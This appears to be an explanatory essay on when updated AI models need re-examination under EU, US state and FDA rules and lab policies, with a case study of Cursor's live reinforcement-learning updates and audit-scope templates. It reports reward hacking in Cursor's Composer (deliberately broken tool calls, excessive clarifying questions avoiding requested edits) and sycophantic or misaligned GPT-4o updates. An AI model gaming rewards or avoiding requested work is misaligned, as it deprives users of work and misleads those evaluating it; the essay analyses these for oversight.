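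The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before release, the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification" after release.

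The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a substantial change as one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The test therefore compares the system's behaviour and use with a written plan. A provider might retrain every weight without making a substantial change, or might make one by putting an unchanged model file to a new use.

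The Act also allows for systems that fail condition 4. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes in a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page, which explains the rule's purpose, adds that the provider must have assessed them at the time.

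The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left both rules unchanged, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives their new start dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

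*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, applies the definition of a substantial modification to a hiring tool. A retailer buys a tool that was assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose employees for promotion, gives it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification.

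Smaller changes to the same tool are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain it on the past year's applications, which could make it less accurate for some groups. The retailer might also lower the score needed for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without changing any weights. Or the vendor might replace the language model the tool runs on.

In each case, whether a changed model needs a new assessment depends largely on how broadly the provider wrote the first one. A provider could avoid later assessments by describing future changes vaguely, so an examiner should ask for a limit and a test for every planned change.

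A planned change can also cause trouble in another system. CERRE describes a hospital where one tool estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second tool uses the estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. Suppose the second tool raises an alarm more readily for patients whose estimated risk is above 10%. If an update to the first tool lowers a patient's estimate from 12% to 8%, the second tool will raise an alarm less readily for that patient, although nobody has changed the second tool.

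Small updates can also add up to a substantial change, and the Act currently has no check for this. CERRE, whose project received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, wants most routine updates to stay outside the rule, but suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates has become substantial.

Under the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, certificates from outside assessment bodies last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the other high-risk uses. But providers of hiring tools assess their own systems, so they have no certificate that could expire.

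### The one-third test for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, separate rules have applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when the Commission considers a changed model to be new. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

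Whether a changed model needs a new examination depends on who changed it. If the original provider trains it further, it remains the same model, however much compute the provider uses. The Commission treats everything the provider does to the model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of one lifecycle.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

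The guidelines include a common approximation for the training compute of large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a larger model on the same text takes more compute, so a fixed compute limit would be stricter for larger models. With a relative limit, a company can train any model on about a third as much text as its original developer used.

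A company that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

However, compute is a poor guide to behaviour. GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding answers. At 500 tokens per answer, that would be 3 million tokens, about one two-millionth of the 6 trillion that Ai2 used to pre-train Olmo 3. A company could therefore seriously change a model's behaviour without using anywhere near a third of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities, but chose it partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

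The rule for original providers misses different cases, such as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. That update would not have counted as a new model, because OpenAI had trained the original. Providers of models with systemic risk must still assess that risk throughout the model's lifecycle, including before important decisions about the model.

The compute total also depends on what providers have to count. When checking whether a model has systemic risk, they must include the compute they used to generate private synthetic data, even for examples they discarded. They may leave out the compute used to train reward models and distillation teachers, so the total can exclude two of the ancestors that an auditor most needs to know about.

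### How California and New York count later training

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes the initial training and later fine-tuning or other modifications.

Suppose a base model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and a second company adds 2 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the result a frontier model in California. The added training is only 22% of the original, so under the Commission's test the second company would not normally become the provider of a new model.

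The threshold determines whether SB 53 applies, but not when a developer has to examine a model again. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The largest developers must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. An auditor can therefore check whether a developer followed its own rule, but the rule might be weak.

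New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed that June counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This would have covered some models that have fairly little training of their own and gain most of their abilities from a teacher. Amendments later brought the Act closer to California's law.

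### Approving a procedure for change in advance

US medical device law allows regulators to approve a method of changing a product along with the product itself. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

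In its final guidance on plans for AI devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The assessment should cover the combined effect of all the modifications as well as the effect of each one.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on scans from new hospitals, provided that the new version finds at least 92% of strokes in a reserved set of scans and does no more than 1 percentage point worse than the authorised version for any age group. A version that meets both conditions could go into use without a new application to the FDA. The manufacturer would need to apply again for a version that also looks for tumours, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

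The FDA approves a training procedure before the later starting models exist, but this approach doesn't depend on condition 2. The plan requires a test after each update, so it doesn't rely on retraining having the same effect every time. The approval covers both the procedure and its limits.

The plan protects patients only against problems that its tests can detect. If the reserved scans include few children, for example, the tests could miss a drop in accuracy for children. The manufacturer could also gradually fit the model to the reserved scans by using them to choose between many versions, so a long-running plan needs fresh test data.

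### What makes AI companies test again

AI companies' safety frameworks also set conditions for new tests, mostly for dangerous capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as raw compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

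Anthropic counted six months of improvements by the calendar because it had no good way to measure how much they had changed the model. Under a calendar trigger, small changes that build up slowly will still lead to an examination, but the examination may come too late after a sudden change. In 2026, Anthropic reorganised its policy around regular risk reports.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework is based more directly on capabilities and use. It covers new systems that substantially advance what AI can do, and smaller updates that unexpectedly increase a model's capabilities. It also covers changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it, if the earlier safety findings no longer reasonably apply.

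OpenAI can't know that an update has unexpectedly improved a model until it tests the model, so this trigger depends on a quick check of every update. The trigger could also miss updates that make a model worse without making it more capable, such as the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

| Rule | What it looks at | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Behaviour and intended purpose, compared with the provider's plan | Small updates that add up, and effects on connected systems |
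| Commission's one-third test | Compute, and who did the training | Short fine-tuning with large effects |
| SB 53 | Total compute to decide which models are covered, then the developer's own criteria | Smaller models, and changes that the developer's criteria overlook |
| FDA change control plan | Method, with tests of behaviour | Problems that the planned tests don't measure |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Effective compute and time | Sudden changes from a little training |
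| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Capabilities and conditions of use | Bad behaviour that doesn't come from greater capability |

### Cursor's live updates

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI models write and change code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company retrains its Composer model on users' responses. The process has five steps:

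1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to calculate a change to all the model's weights.
4. It tests the new checkpoint for significant drops in performance, partly with its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint to users and begins again.

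The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor works this fast so that the training data come from the model it is training, or nearly the same one. Older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If Cursor released a checkpoint every five hours, it would release 8,760/5 = 1,752 a year.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users.

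| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edits remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

These changes are encouraging, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to the kind of user response that Cursor trains on. They would show little about faults that users don't notice at once, such as a security flaw in working code.

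Training on live responses also caused two faults in the rewards. In one, Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had incorrectly called a tool, such as one for reading files or running commands, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer succeeded at a task 30% of the time. A real attempt would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a broken call would avoid any penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

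The other fault was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward kept favouring them and the editing rate fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor discovered the broken calls.

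Cursor had previously used a similar incentive on purpose. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes the training of Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next change. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

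The model therefore does best by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). A reward of zero for doing nothing worked well for Tab, where an unwanted suggestion distracts the user. But in Composer, a similar incentive led the model to avoid work that users had asked for.

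A checksum would not have distinguished the faulty Composer updates from the good ones, since every update changes the weights. Measuring compute would not have distinguished them either. An auditor would have needed to track specific behaviours, such as the share of broken tool calls and the share of requests that led to an edit, and to see the reward rules, which outsiders normally can't see.

Testing every checkpoint is useful, but it can miss a slow decline if each checkpoint only has to match the one before. If the tests can detect a drop of 1 percentage point and each update lowers the score by 0.01 points, each update would pass, but after 1,752 updates the score would be 17.5 points lower. Cursor could catch this decline by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed earlier one that had passed a full examination.

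### Counting the compute in Cursor's updates

The result of the Commission's one-third test for live updates depends on whether one adds them together. In an invented example, suppose the base model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and each update takes 10²¹, roughly what the formula 6PD gives for training 32 billion weights on 5 billion tokens. A single update is then 0.02% of the original training compute, far below a third.

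A third of the original is about 1.667 × 10²⁴ operations, and the running total passes this after 1,667 updates, or about 347 days at one every five hours. The company therefore becomes the provider of a new model within a year if the updates are counted together, but never does if each is counted separately.

The Commission's guidelines refer to the compute for "the modification" and have no rule for adding up the compute from successive modifications. They do tell providers to track total compute throughout a model's lifecycle, but the purpose is to find out whether the model has passed 10²⁵ operations and may have systemic risk.

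Adding the updates together seems the better reading. The Commission chose the threshold because it expects that much training to change a model significantly, and the final model is just as changed when the training is divided into 1,667 parts. If each update were counted separately, a company could avoid the rule by splitting one long training run into short ones. But until the Commission clarifies this, a company could reasonably argue for either reading.

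The result also depends on what the company knows about its base model. If the company could not estimate the compute used to train that model, and the model did not have systemic risk, the limit would be a third of 10²³ operations. In the invented example, the company would pass that limit after 34 updates, or about a week.

The sum matters less in Cursor's own case because of what the company has disclosed about its real models. After users found references to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on that model. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor had continued the pre-training and added large-scale reinforcement learning. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to Cursor, only about a quarter of the compute came from the base model.

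If a quarter of the total compute came from the base model, Cursor's own training took about three times as much compute as the original, or nine times the Commission's threshold. Cursor may have counted compute that the Commission would exclude, such as that used to train reward models. But Composer 2 would still exceed the threshold if only slightly more than a ninth of Cursor's training compute counted.

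Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi K2.5, as DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains. In *Model Drop*, handyai (2026) puts Cursor's share of Composer 2.5's compute at 85%, about 5.7 times the base model's share. The DeepLearning.AI article also reports that Cursor is now training new models from scratch, which would make it the original provider of those models.

By the Commission's indicator, Cursor had probably made a new general-purpose model before it released Composer 2. A company could contest this by showing that its model can do only a narrow range of tasks. If Cursor is the provider, its later training would seem to fall under the rule for providers, so no number of live updates would produce another new model. The 347-day calculation matters more for a company that begins live updates on a nearly unmodified base.

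California's count would keep growing, but slowly. If the invented base supplied a quarter of the compute, the released model would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ operations in total. At 10²¹ operations per update, it would need another 80,000 updates, or about 46 years, to reach 10²⁶.

Neither rule specifies when an auditor should examine Composer again. The auditor could borrow from the FDA's approach and examine the reward rules, data collection and release tests once, then set limits that every checkpoint must meet. The auditor could fully examine one checkpoint a month and ask for an earlier examination if Cursor changed the reward rules. This would mean 12 scheduled examinations a year instead of up to 1,752.

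### Writing the scope of an audit

An audit report should state which system the auditor examined and which later versions the findings cover. The entries below are invented examples for a coding assistant whose developer updates it every five hours.

| Item | Example entry | When the findings stop applying |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Version 812, with its full checksum | A later version falls outside the permitted changes |
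| Adapters | None | Anyone attaches an adapter |
| Memory | Tested empty, and with 20 sample user profiles | The developer changes what the product saves or how it uses saved notes |
| Prompt | System prompt 14, four named tools, and inputs of up to 100,000 tokens | The developer changes the prompt or tools, or allows longer inputs |
| Permitted changes | Updates from training procedure 7 that pass the release tests and stay within the limits below | The developer changes the base model, objective, reward rules or type of data |
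| Expiry | March 31, 2027, or 500 updates after version 812 | Whichever comes first |

The limits for permitted changes should be numbers that the developer can check automatically. For this assistant, the auditor might require that broken tool calls stay below 2%, that the editing rate stays within 5 percentage points of version 812, and that the score on a set of security tests falls by no more than 1 point. Every comparison is with version 812, so a long series of small declines would eventually exceed a limit.

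The auditor should set these limits after measuring how much the results vary by chance. If repeated runs of the same checkpoint differ by 2 points on the security tests, a limit of 1 point would often stop harmless updates. The auditor could then use more test questions or set a wider limit. The developer should also keep some questions out of the release tests, so that repeatedly selecting models by their test scores doesn't gradually fit the model to every question.

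A count of updates is useful alongside a date because the pace of updates can change. Findings that expire at the 500th update would last about 104 days at one update every five hours, but about 42 days if the developer cut the cycle to two hours, which is close to the pace Jain describes for Tab. A system that released a checkpoint every five hours could go through about 7,000 of them during a four-year certificate.

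Memory should be listed separately from the checkpoint because two users with the same checkpoint can have different saved notes. The findings should not be applied to notes much longer than those tested.

A short statement can then accompany the results, such as "These findings apply to version 812 without adapters, under system prompt 14 and the tested memory settings. They also apply to later versions from training procedure 7 that stay within the listed limits, until March 31, 2027 or 500 updates, whichever comes first." A customer who runs the model with a different system prompt can see that the findings don't cover that use.

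When the findings stop applying, the auditor doesn't always have to repeat every test. CERRE points out that under the EU's general product guidance, companies don't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. For software with separate parts, an engineer can often identify those aspects. This is harder after retraining, because training on one subject can change a model's answers about another. If only the memory feature has changed, the auditor can start with the tests that involve memory. After a change to the reward rules, the auditor should also repeat the tests of unrelated behaviour.
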